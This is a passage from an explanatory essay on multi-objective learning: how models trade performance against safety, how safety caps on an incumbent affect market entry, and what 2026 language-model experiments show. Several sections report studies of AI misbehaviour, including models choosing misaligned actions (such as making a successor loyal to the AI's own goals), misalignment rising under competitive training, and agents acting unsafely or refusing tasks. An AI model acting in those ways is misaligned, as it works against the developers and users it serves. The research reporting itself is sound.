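The second stage needs good estimates of Σ1 and Σ2, which require inputs but no labels. Wegel and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable, because even a developer who knows both targets exactly has a squared error of at least the order of d/(n + N), where N is the number of additional unlabelled inputs for each objective. The number of labels is the main limit on accuracy only if N is well above nd/log(d), which at d = 1,000 is 145 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one.

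### Decisions based on two noisy scores

In many applications, the separate predictions are scores for a yes-or-no decision. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, consider a company that decides which items to select, for instance which videos to promote. Each item has a profit p and an effect on public welfare s, either of which can be negative. The company learns to predict both and selects an item if

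w p̂ + (1 − w) ŝ ≥ 0

where p̂ and ŝ are the predictions. With exact predictions, this rule produces the whole frontier as w goes from 1 to 0. With errors, the weighted total of profit and welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

w E|p̂ − p| + (1 − w) E|ŝ − s|

An inaccurate welfare score therefore does little harm while its weight is small.

The correlation between profit and welfare also matters. If both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each prediction has an independent normal error of variance 1, the weighted total per item at w = 0.5 is:

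| Correlation | Exact scores | Noisy scores | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 58% |
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 77% |

Noise moves the frontier inwards in every row, and moves it furthest where the objectives conflict. When profit and welfare tend to rise together, each score contains some information about the other, and the errors partly cancel. When profit and welfare conflict, the weighted total is small for most items, so the same errors reverse more decisions.

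Giving an objective more weight doesn't always improve performance on it. Rolf and colleagues simulated a case in which welfare and profit had a correlation of 0.5, and the errors in their scores had standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Under the same normal assumptions, selecting by the welfare score alone gives an average welfare of 0.18 per item, but equal weights give 0.22, because the accurate profit score is also evidence about welfare. Replacing each score with the best estimate of its quantity given both scores fixes this. Rolf and colleagues prove that thresholding these estimates is optimal among all rules that use only the two scores.

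They also tested the rule on data about abalone, a shellfish. Profit depended on the animal's meat and shell, and welfare depended on its age, since harvesting older animals is more sustainable. With 33 training examples, 1 per cent of the original set, the rule still produced a useful range of compromises between profit and welfare. With 16 examples, the welfare predictions were so poor that giving them any weight reduced welfare.

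Their other experiment covered 39,817 YouTube videos. The profit score rose with the logarithm of a video's views, and the quality score fell with the estimated probability that the video promoted a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the rule that maximised engagement, the company could raise average quality by 1.1 per cent while losing 0.1 per cent of engagement. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, raising quality by a further 0.3 per cent reduced engagement by 5.2 per cent. The first gain in quality requires little loss of engagement here as well, although the decisions are binary, because the first videos to be dropped are low in quality and barely profitable. These figures assume that the predicted scores are right. Rolf and colleagues could check the scores only on 541 hand-labelled videos, which had also been used to train the quality predictor, and they acknowledge that this check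 is probably optimistic.

### When the parts don't determine the compromise

Learning each objective well isn't always enough to find a good compromise. In an example from So's slides *Toward a theory of multi-objective learning* (2025), coin 1 lands heads with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.51, and coin 2 with a probability of either 0.49 or 0.5. Heads is always a best guess for coin 1, and tails for coin 2. If one guess has to serve for both coins, it should be heads when coin 1 is biased and coin 2 is fair, and tails in the opposite case. Even if one already knows the best guess for each coin, distinguishing these cases requires measuring a bias of 0.01, which takes on the order of 10,000 flips.

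*On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* turns this into a theorem about classifiers that a developer judges by their share of mistakes. Let K be the number of objectives and d the VC dimension of the classifiers under consideration, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. To come within ε of the best classifier for every weighting of the objectives, a developer needs at least the order of

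Kd/ε²

labels. This holds even if the developer already knows the best classifier for each objective and has unlimited unlabelled inputs.

With squared loss, the difficulty disappears. The best prediction for coin 1 is then its probability of heads, 0.5 or 0.51, so anyone who has solved the separate tasks already knows the biases. In general, the excess loss of a predictor g on objective k is

E[(f_k(x) − g(x))²]

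where f_k is the best predictor for that objective and the average is over its inputs. The labels appear only through f_k. The same kind of decomposition holds for all Bregman losses, a family that includes squared loss and the negative-logarithm loss of language models.

This allows a method called pseudo-labelling. The developer first fits a simple predictor to the labelled data for each objective and uses it to label many unlabelled inputs from the same objective. For each desired trade-off, the developer then fits a more flexible predictor to these artificial labels.

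The flexible predictor is necessary when the two objectives have different inputs. If p1(x) and p2(x) are the frequencies of input x in the performance and safety data, the best unrestricted compromise under squared loss is

g(x) = v(x)f1(x) + (1 − v(x))f2(x)

v(x) = wp1(x)/(wp1(x) + (1 − w)p2(x))

At w = 0.5, a query that is nine times as frequent among the performance inputs as among the safety inputs gets a mix of 90 per cent performance output and 10 per cent safety output. The compromise can therefore vary a lot between queries even if f1 and f2 are simple, and we can learn how it varies from unlabelled data. If both objectives have the same inputs, v(x) = w for every query, and the compromise is the plain average of the central model.

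In one simulation, *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* gives each objective a different constant as its correct output, while the frequencies of the inputs rise and fall in waves. The weight v(x) therefore varies between 0.15 and 0.85. With 4,096 unlabelled inputs for each objective, pseudo-labelling came close to the best compromise using few labels. Fitting the flexible predictor directly to labelled data needed on the order of 4,096 labels to do as well. Adding unlabelled inputs for only one objective eventually stopped helping, because the other objective limited the accuracy.

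The general guarantee is less favourable than the simulation. It requires on the order of K times d_simple/ε⁴ labels, where d_simple measures the complexity of the separate predictors. Suppose there are K = 2 objectives, with d_simple = 10 and d = 10,000 for the flexible class. At ε = 0.1, pseudo-labelling needs on the order of 200,000 labels, compared with 2 million for direct fitting. At ε = 0.01, its guarantee is worse than the one for direct fitting, requiring 2 billion labels rather than 200 million. Under stronger assumptions, such as losses that curve upwards everywhere, the requirement falls to d_simple/ε per objective, or 2,000 labels in total at ε = 0.01. The developer also has to choose a simple class that contains the best predictor for each objective. Otherwise, the artificial labels are biased, and more unlabelled inputs won't correct them.

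Separate fits also help if the developer wants to minimise the larger of the two losses instead of their sum. Suppose the two targets are a squared distance of 1 apart, the performance labels have random errors of variance 1, and the safety labels have none. The performance loss, measured against the labels, can't fall below 1, so minimising the larger loss selects the pure performance predictor, for which both losses are 1. The developer can find the minimum performance loss by fitting the performance labels separately. Subtracting it from the performance loss and then minimising the larger loss gives the even compromise, with an excess loss of 0.25 on each objective.

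### Multiplying two policies

For language models, the separate predictors can be whole policies. A policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a request. Developers often train it to earn a high reward while paying a KL penalty, which is a charge b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π0, usually the model before this training. The policy that maximises the average reward minus this charge is

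π(y) = π0(y)e^(r(y)/b)/Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that the objective equals b log Z minus b times the divergence of the trained policy from this π, and a divergence is never negative.

Let π1 be the policy trained on the performance reward r1, and π2 the one trained on the safety reward r2, with the same π0 and b. For the weighted reward wr1 + (1 − w)r2, the numerator is

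π0e^((wr1 + (1−w)r2)/b) = (π0e^(r1/b))^w × (π0e^(r2/b))^(1−w)

The policy trained on the weighted reward is therefore proportional to

π1(y)^w × π2(y)^(1−w)

A developer who has the two policies can produce every compromise between them without further training, by multiplying these powers and rescaling the result.

The table shows this calculation for three answers, with w = 0.5, b = 0.5 and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one third.

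| Answer | r1 | r2 | π1 | π2 | Product, rescaled | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Partial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Training directly on the weighted rewards, which are 1, 1.5 and 1, gives the same probabilities as the product. The full answer, for example, has probability e²/(e² + e³ + e²) ≈ 0.21.

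A language model trained on a pooled set of example answers, half of them written by each policy, learns the plain average of the two policies' probabilities. This model mostly alternates between full answers and refusals. The product of the probabilities favours the partial answer, which is reasonably likely under both policies, and earns an average of 1.29 on each reward, compared with 1.13 for the plain average. For policies, pooling the labels and combining separate models therefore lead to different compromises, even with unlimited data.

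The identity is exact only if both policies are optimal for their rewards. If training instead makes each policy optimal for a distorted version of its reward, the product is optimal for the weighted average of those distorted rewards.

It also applies to whole answers, whereas language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Multiplying and rescaling the probabilities at each token gives a different result. Suppose both policies begin with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" the other half. After "Sorry", they continue identically. After "Sure", one gives a full answer 99 per cent of the time and a harmless alternative otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The product over whole answers begins with "Sure" only 17 per cent of the time, because the policies disagree about what comes next. The token-by-token product still begins with "Sure" half the time, because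 later disagreement doesn't affect the probabilities of the first token.

### Averaging the weights

Multiplying policies requires running two models for every answer. In 2023, Ramé and colleagues proposed a method called rewarded soups that takes less computation. The developer trains copies of one model on different rewards, then averages their weights (the numbers inside the network) into a single model.

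Averaging the weights reproduces a product of policies exactly if the scores that the network turns into probabilities are linear in the weights that training changes, for example if training changes only the last layer. Averaging the weights then averages the scores, which multiplies the token probabilities in the required proportions, although the problem with whole answers remains.

When training changes several layers, averaging the weights only approximates averaging the outputs. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx, and both copies start from (1, 1). If one copy moves to (1.1, 1) and the other to (1, 1.1), both return 1.1x, and the copy with their average weights, (1.05, 1.05), returns 1.1025x. If they move to (2, 1) and (1, 2), both return 2x, but the averaged copy returns 2.25x. Moving ten times as far makes the error a hundred times as large, so averaging is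 most accurate when training has changed the weights only slightly. A strong KL penalty makes small changes more likely, but it limits how much the policies can differ, not how much their weights can.

Even for linear models, averaging the weights can miss the best compromise, as in the example with correlated inputs. This can't happen if the two losses are quadratic and their matrices of second derivatives are proportional, the condition Toure and colleagues used for the shape of the frontier. There is no such guarantee for large networks. A developer can test averaging by training one more model on the equally weighted reward and comparing it with the average of the two separate models.

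## What does the model say about competition between developers?

Jagadeesan and colleagues built the central model to study market entry. Large AI companies collect data from their users, train better models with it and attract more users, so policymakers worry that newcomers will never catch up. This worry depends on performance alone deciding which company wins, but a large company also has to satisfy regulators and avoid scandals, which can make its model perform worse.

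### The market-entry threshold

The model has two companies, an incumbent and a newcomer. Each aims for the best performance that its safety cap allows. The incumbent's cap, τ_I, is stricter than the newcomer's, τ_E. Users pick the best-performing model from the companies that stay within their caps. The market-entry threshold, N_E, is the number of training examples the newcomer needs for its performance loss to be no higher than the incumbent's.

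In the simplest case, the incumbent has unlimited data and the newcomer has no cap. By the frontier formula, the incumbent's performance loss is (√L* − √τ_I)². The newcomer labels all its data for performance, so its loss is N^−ν up to a constant. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives Theorem 1:

N_E = Θ((√L* − √τ_I)^(−2/ν))

If τ_I is L* or more, the cap has no effect, and no finite dataset is enough for the newcomer. The table uses L* = 1 and ν = 0.34, with all constants set to 1.

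| Incumbent's cap | Incumbent's performance loss | Examples the newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 59 |
| 0.49 | 0.09 | 1,200 |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 13,000 |
| 0.81 | 0.01 | 760,000 |

The constants are unknown, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers. Relaxing the incumbent's cap from 0.49 to 0.64 means an entrant needs about 11 times as much data, whatever the constant.

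Closer agreement between the two targets also protects the incumbent. With a cap of 0.49, reducing the size of the conflict from 1 to 0.6 raises the threshold for entry from 1,200 examples to about 4.3 million. Research that lets developers make models safer with less loss of performance would therefore make entry harder, because the incumbent's stricter cap would no longer limit its performance much.

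### An incumbent with limited data

Theorem 4 gives the incumbent a finite number of examples, N_I, and still leaves the newcomer without a cap. The incumbent's loss then goes through the three ranges of the scaling law for mixed labels, while the newcomer's loss keeps falling as N^−ν. Let G_I be the performance loss the incumbent would have with unlimited data, and let c = √(G_I(1 − ρ)). Up to constants, the threshold is:

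| Incumbent's data | Range of N_I | Threshold N_E |
|---|---|---|
| Small | up to c^(−1/ν) | N_I |
| Intermediate | from there to G_I^(−1/2 − 1/ν) (1 − ρ)^(1/2) | (N_I/c)^(1/(ν+1)) |
| Large | above that | G_I^(−1/ν) |

At ν = 0.34, the threshold first grows in proportion to N_I, then as N_I^0.75, and then no longer depends on N_I. The next table shows this for three caps, again using L* = 1 in place of 1 − ρ.

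| Incumbent's examples | Cap of 0.49 | Cap of 0.64 | Cap of 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 430 | 580 | 970 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 | 5,400 |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 13,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 13,000 | 170,000 |
| 10 million | 1,200 | 13,000 | 760,000 |

When the incumbent has little data, its safety labels barely affect performance, so a newcomer needs about as much data as the incumbent to compete. The newcomer's advantage appears only as the incumbent gathers more data. With a cap of 0.81 and an incumbent that has a million examples, a newcomer can compete with about a sixth as much data. Past 7.6 million examples, more data no longer protects the incumbent from newcomers.

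### A newcomer with its own cap

In Theorem 5 the incumbent has unlimited data again, but the newcomer also has a cap, which is looser than the incumbent's. Let G_E be the performance loss the newcomer would have with unlimited data, and let D = G_I − G_E be its advantage. The newcomer matches the incumbent once its limited data add no more than D to its loss. Let c now be √(G_E(1 − ρ)). The scaling law for the excess loss then gives, up to constants,

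N_E = D^(−1/ν) if D is at least c

N_E = c D^(−(ν+1)/ν) if D is smaller

With ν = 0.34, the exponents of D are −2.94 and −3.94. For a given G_E, halving the advantage therefore multiplies the data requirement by 7.7 in the first range and by 15 in the second. A third, steeper range, for very small D, has exponent −(ν′+1)/ν′. It corresponds to the last stage of the excess loss, which never begins at ν = 0.34, although Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that a language-model market could reach this range.

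The theorem applies when both caps allow at least three quarters of the labels to be for performance. In the table below, L* = 1 and the incumbent's cap is 0.64.

| Newcomer's cap | Advantage D | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 13,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.0375 | 21,000 |
| 0.81 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| 0.72 | 0.0175 | 1.3 million |
| 0.67 | 0.0076 | 40 million |

If the caps are equal, D is zero and the newcomer can't match an incumbent with unlimited data.

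### Easier entry, less safety

Jagadeesan and colleagues draw two conclusions for regulators. Stricter scrutiny of dominant companies can make the market more competitive, but newcomers enter it by being less safe, which the paper describes as a race to the bottom.

The first example shows how large that cost can be. A newcomer with 1,200 examples and no cap has the same performance loss as the incumbent, 0.09, but its safety loss is 1 instead of 0.49. Users who switch at this point gain no performance and get a less safe model. (They might still benefit from lower prices, which the model leaves out.)

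Tightening a cap on the incumbent's safety loss can therefore make the market as a whole less safe. Suppose everyone uses an incumbent with a safety loss of 0.64, and a regulator lowers the incumbent's cap to 0.49. If more than 29 per cent of users then move to a newcomer with a safety loss of 1, the average safety loss across users is higher than before.

A regulator can limit this by capping the newcomer too. In the last table, a newcomer capped at 0.81 can still enter with about 100,000 examples. Tightening the cap to 0.72 requires 13 times as much data for a modest gain in safety. If the regulator wants both competition and safety, a moderately looser cap for newcomers seems better than no cap or an equal one, although the right level depends on constants that nobody has measured.

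### Does scrutiny grow with size?

Everything above depends on the incumbent having the stricter cap. Jagadeesan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the public is more likely to notice the failures of a company that answers more queries. If one answer in a million causes a scandal, a company that gives 100 million answers a day has 100 scandals a day, while one that gives 100,000 has one every ten days. The second reason is regulation. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's bill SB 1047, which both included stricter requirements for companies that train with a lot of computing power.

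The federal government has rescinded the order, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and SB 1047 never became law. But three states have since enacted laws with similar thresholds. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

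The Illinois law comes close to the model's assumption because it has separate tiers for developers of different sizes. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, any developer above the computing threshold must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and pay for independent yearly audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the first duties, such as disclosing who owns the company, begin in January 2027, and that the frameworks, incident reports and audits begin in January 2028.

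A newcomer that needs only a fraction of the incumbent's data will probably also use less computing power, so it may stay below the computing threshold. That advantage could shrink as training gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Small companies would still benefit from the revenue threshold.

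These laws are a weaker match for the cap itself. The Illinois law mainly requires plans, reports and audits concerning catastrophic risks. It does not limit how often a model may give harmful answers, so a large developer could comply without changing its training labels much. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which would be odd if the company expected the law to make its models perform much worse relative to those of smaller rivals. It may also have had other reasons, such as wanting similar rules in every state.

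Jagadeesan and colleagues expect their findings to extend to social media, where the assumption probably holds better. The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms with more than 45 million monthly users greater responsibility for finding and removing illegal or harmful content.

### What if users want safety?

Users in the model ignore safety unless a company exceeds its cap. If they cared about it directly, entry could be much harder. Suppose users choose the company with the lowest total of performance loss plus 0.2 times safety loss, with L* = 1 and the incumbent's safety loss capped at 0.49. The incumbent's total is 0.188. A newcomer's best possible total is 0.167, using 83 per cent performance labels. The newcomer's largest possible advantage is therefore 0.021, down from 0.09 when users ignore safety. To beat the incumbent, it needs on the order of 100,000 examples instead of 1,200,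 even if the mixed labels don't slow its learning. Once users give safety a weight of 0.43 or more, the incumbent no longer loses any users because of its cap, and a newcomer can't match its unlimited data.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market where customers do pay for safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice. They can reduce that cost by collecting safety data themselves, or the provider can train a safer model and charge more for it.

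For example, suppose a firm's accidents cost 10,000/n, where n is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot, and each unit of data costs 1. The firm's total cost is lowest at n = 100. If the provider's training is already equivalent to 60 units of the firm's data, the firm adds only 40. This saves the firm 60, and the provider can recover part of that saving through the access fee.

The provider may still invest too little in safety. With three such firms and equal bargaining power, an extra unit of safety saves the firms 3 in total, but a provider that charges by subscription gets only 1.5. The firms themselves generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with lower accident costs also takes sales from its rivals.

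Tsoy's model weakens the assumption that safety never attracts customers, but it doesn't test Theorem 1, because it has no newcomer and more safety data never makes a developer's model less useful. It covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more data, not catastrophic risks. A business that loses money when its chatbot makes mistakes has a reason to buy safety, but a person who wants help with something dangerous does not.

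*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) also provides some evidence that competing for an audience makes models less safe. When language models were trained to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media, gains in performance consistently came with more misaligned behaviour. This fits the idea of a race to the bottom, but the audiences were simulated, and the experiments did not compare large companies with small ones.

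Users also differ in what they want from a model. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that a newcomer might enter by specialising in certain queries, even without a looser safety cap. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) finds that when users choose among competing predictors, a firm that simply maximises its overall accuracy can hurt both itself and users. The threshold may therefore overstate what a company that serves a niche well needs to enter.

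### After the newcomer arrives

Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether a newcomer that matches the incumbent once will survive. If scrutiny grows with size, a successful newcomer will eventually face the incumbent's cap. Suppose the newcomer enters with 1,200 examples and a performance loss of 0.09, and then has to meet the cap of 0.49. It must now label 30 per cent of its data for safety, which raises its performance loss to at least 0.12. Users would then return to the incumbent, unless the newcomer had collected far more data by then.

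The incumbent can also respond, for instance by cutting its prices. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), which models competition between AI developers, an incumbent can keep a rival out by charging a fee too low for the rival to enter profitably. Charging a low fee earlier also increases use of the incumbent's model, and what the incumbent learns from that use helps it keep its customer. Both effects could stop a newcomer that has enough data to match the incumbent's performance.

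### Rules for developers and for their customers

The central model also leaves out the many companies that build products on another developer's model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a case where one developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

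Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, and revenue is 4 times the product's safety level. The developer first raises safety from zero, and the specialist then raises it further. Each company's cost is the square of the increase it makes. Without regulation, each raises safety by 1, so the product reaches a safety level of 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
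|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

When only the specialist has to reach a safety of 1.8, the developer can leave all the work to the specialist. Safety falls to 1.8 and the developer's profit rises. When both companies have suitable minimums, the product is safer and both earn more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

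Tsoy, by contrast, finds that a minimum for the firms that use the model never reduces the provider's investment. The difference probably comes from when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests, so the developer gets nothing extra for reducing the specialist's work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so the provider gets part of what it saves the firms. But Tsoy also finds that a very strict minimum can make the provider leave the market. A rule meant to restrain an incumbent could then reduce competition, the opposite of the prediction in Theorem 1.

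## Do language models behave as the toy models predict?

The market model applies to real developers only if a language model responds to mixed labels roughly as a regression does. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence about this, although the researchers did not set out to test the toy models. The largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

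### Is there a curved frontier?

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't give the new dose. A careful agent checks the records or asks the user instead of guessing. A judge model gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

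Plaut trained four open models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one. Some runs used pairs that differed in safety, some used pairs that differed in helpfulness, some used one kind after the other, and some trained on both goals at once. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, and scored each model's test results with a different judge from the one that had scored its training data.

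Across all runs, the more a model gained in safety, the more it lost in helpfulness. A linear fit explained 77 per cent of the variation. No run clearly improved both scores, and training on both goals at once gave a result on the same line.

Plaut's R² of 0.77 for a straight line is also consistent with the regression's curved frontier, √L1 + √L2 = √L*. Pooled fits with the mixing fraction α spread evenly from 0 to 1 have losses exactly on this curve, yet a straight line fitted to those losses has an R² of 49/64, or about 0.77. If α only ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, the R² is 0.94. The match with Plaut's figure is a coincidence, since his results come from four models and contain noise. His scores are also not squared losses. If a score falls in proportion to the distance from a target, the regression predicts a straight line too.

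There is a more serious problem with reading the line as a frontier. Plaut lists the typical scores for different kinds of behaviour, including these:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the task | 3 | 0 |
| Completing the task directly but unsafely | 0 to 1 | 3 |
| Offering clear options without acting | 3 | 2 |
| Gathering information, then acting safely | 3 | 3 |

An agent can get full marks for both helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose attempts were in the training data, averaged at least 2.48 for helpfulness and 2.19 for safety with either judge. The trained models fell well short of the best combinations of scores possible on the task, so the line shows the results of this training rather than the limits of the task.

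Plaut suggests that a shortage of data may be the cause, because the runs on both goals had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each goal alone. The rule for choosing the pairs may matter more. In these runs, the two answers in a pair had to differ by at least 2 points in the average of their two scores. A refusal with scores of 3 and 0 averages 1.5, which is less than 2 points from every other possible average, so no pair contained one. A reckless success averages 1.5 or 2, too high for any other answer to beat it by 2 points, so it could never be the rejected answer. The data therefore lacked the comparison the models most needed, a pair in which a careful success beat a reckless one.

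Plaut's main finding is that the order of training matters. Models kept 84 per cent of the safety gain when helpfulness training followed safety training, but only 4 to 11 per cent of the helpfulness gain when the order was reversed. Plaut argues that DPO's penalty for departing from the starting model can't explain this result, because the same penalty allowed a large change in the first round of safety training.

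A one-dimensional model suggests that the penalty could explain the result after all. In this model, the helpfulness target is at 0, the safety target is at 1, and each round of training covers a fraction m of the distance to its target. Plaut's models were helpful but unsafe at the start, so they begin at 0. Safety training moves them to m, and helpfulness training then moves them back by only m², which preserves a share 1 − m of the safety gain. In the opposite order, helpfulness training changes nothing, and safety training then moves the models to m, just as it would have done alone. With m = 0.16, 84 per cent of the safety gain persists and none of the helpfulness gain does. This explanation requires the safety target to be far beyond anything the models reached, and nobody has checked whether it is.

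### Does a little safety data go a long way?

In the regression with unlimited data, using a tenth of the labels for safety removes 19 per cent of the safety loss and barely reduces performance. In language models, the effects have sometimes been much larger and sometimes much smaller.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For one version, they added artificial documents, making up about 1 per cent of the text, about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. They gave the models questions in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the AI can make its successor loyal to either the developers' goals or its own.

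On questions that the team's documents covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. On questions that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

In the central model, using 1 per cent of the labels for safety reduces the safety loss by only 2 per cent. The regression with little context overlap matches language models better. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.01, using 1 per cent of the labels for safety cuts the safety loss from 1.01 to 0.26 and raises the performance loss to only 0.0025. This happens because the performance data contain little information about the coefficient that matters most for safety. Documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices may have a similar advantage among general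 web text. Tice and colleagues also tried removing text about AI, which lowered the misalignment rate only to 31 per cent. This result fits the explanation, since removing text gives the model no better examples to learn from.

The loss of capability was larger than expected from the regression. After the same further training, the ordinary model averaged 0.49 on seven capability tests and the model with the added documents averaged 0.45. But the team could run each version only once, so part of this difference may be chance.

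The timing of these documents also mattered. Another version was trained on about a tenth as many, all in the last billion tokens before the further training. It ended up with a capability average of 0.47 and a misalignment rate of 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent for the version trained on them throughout. The solution of a regression doesn't depend on the order of its examples, so the toy models can't explain this effect of timing.

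Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much weaker effects in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which already followed instructions, on 10,000 safety examples, either alone or with 10,000 general ones. They used DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The table shows scores on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. Higher scores are safer.

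| Model and method | At the start | Safety data only | Even mix | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuning | 56.6 | 97.3 | 71.4 | 36% |
| Llama, DPO | 56.6 | 97.7 | 57.3 | 2% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 56% |
| Qwen, DPO | 44.8 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 11% |

In the regression, an even mix removes three quarters of the safety loss. All four results fall far short of that. For fine-tuning, though, the mix was not really even, because the general examples were much longer. In the team's comparison of training costs, the safety examples made up only about 16 per cent of the tokens. At that share the regression predicts a reduction of 29 per cent, and both models did better. DPO compares whole answers, so α = 0.5 describes its mix more accurately, and its results are far worse than the predicted 75 per cent reduction.

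Benchmark scoring could explain some of this variation. A judge usually marks an answer as either safe or unsafe. For the contested query from the first example, the pooled fit returns 4α − 2. If the judge marks every output above 1 as unsafe, lowering α from 1 to 0.76 doesn't change the verdict, but lowering it to 0.74 changes it to safe. The same change in the mix can therefore have no effect on the verdict or reverse it, depending on where α starts.

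To find such jumps, a developer would have to vary the share of safety data in small steps, which neither team did. The Llama-2 experiments on context overlap did vary the weight on safety but did not measure harmful answers.

### Does mixed training land between the specialists?

In the toy models, a pooled fit always lies between the two targets. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* compares reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, only on harmlessness comparisons, or on both. The comparisons come from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements that Bai and colleagues collected. Each of the three kinds of reward model was trained with two model families, three sizes and three random seeds, giving 54 reward models in all.

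The next table gives their accuracy on three tests of helpfulness and the average over all 17. The LLMBar test contains answers that look helpful but don't follow the instruction.

| Test | Harmless model | Helpful model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| MT-Bench, easy | 36.3 | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| LLMBar, neighbouring instructions | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Average of 17 tests | 43.9 | 51.3 | 50.3 |

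The mixed model behaves almost the same as the helpful one and shares its weakness on LLMBar. A regression would behave this way if most of its labels were for helpfulness. The mixed models trained on both parts of HH-RLHF, so the mix depended on the relative size of the two parts rather than on a chosen α. These results are therefore a weak test of the prediction. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, set the mix themselves in their own experiment.

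The paper's main measure is retention, which is the share of judgements the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 57 per cent on the helpfulness tests and 62 per cent on the harmlessness tests. Retention can be this low without a heavy loss, because it compares one model with the better of two on each question. When two specialists disagree about which of two answers is better, one of them is always right, so a single model can rarely match the pair. If all three models guessed at random on such comparisons, retention would be 50 per cent.

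Two other findings fit the regression better. Even when the mixed model ranked the answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of the specialists. The pooled fit also moves towards zero on the contested query, where the targets give 2 and −2 and an even mix returns 0. The paper also finds that less than 5 per cent of neurons matter for both objectives. Copying their activity from the helpful model into the mixed model pushed its judgements one way, and copying it from the harmless model pushed them the other way. This resembles a regression in which one coefficient has to serve both targets.

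In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gave harmless answers to harmful requests, and how often a judge preferred its answers when the requests were ordinary. After DPO on safety data alone, a Llama-3 model scored 90 per cent for harmlessness and 36 per cent for helpfulness. After DPO on helpfulness data alone, it scored 30 and 68 per cent. After DPO on a plain mix of the two, it scored 56 and 71 per cent.

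A model on the straight line between the two specialists that was harmless 56 per cent of the time would score about 54 per cent on helpfulness. The mix scored 17 points higher, which suggests a frontier that bulges outward, as in the regression. But the mix took its helpfulness examples from a different dataset, and better examples may explain part of the difference. They would also explain how the mix could beat the helpfulness specialist on helpfulness, which a pooled fit with unlimited data can't do.

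### How much of the conflict is avoidable?

Several teams claim to have escaped the trade-off. To support that claim, a method has to improve safety without losing capability, or the reverse, compared with the best that ordinary training can do. A method that gains on one measure and loses on the other may have only moved to a different compromise. This may be true of *Alignment Pretraining*, whose models became better aligned but slightly less capable.

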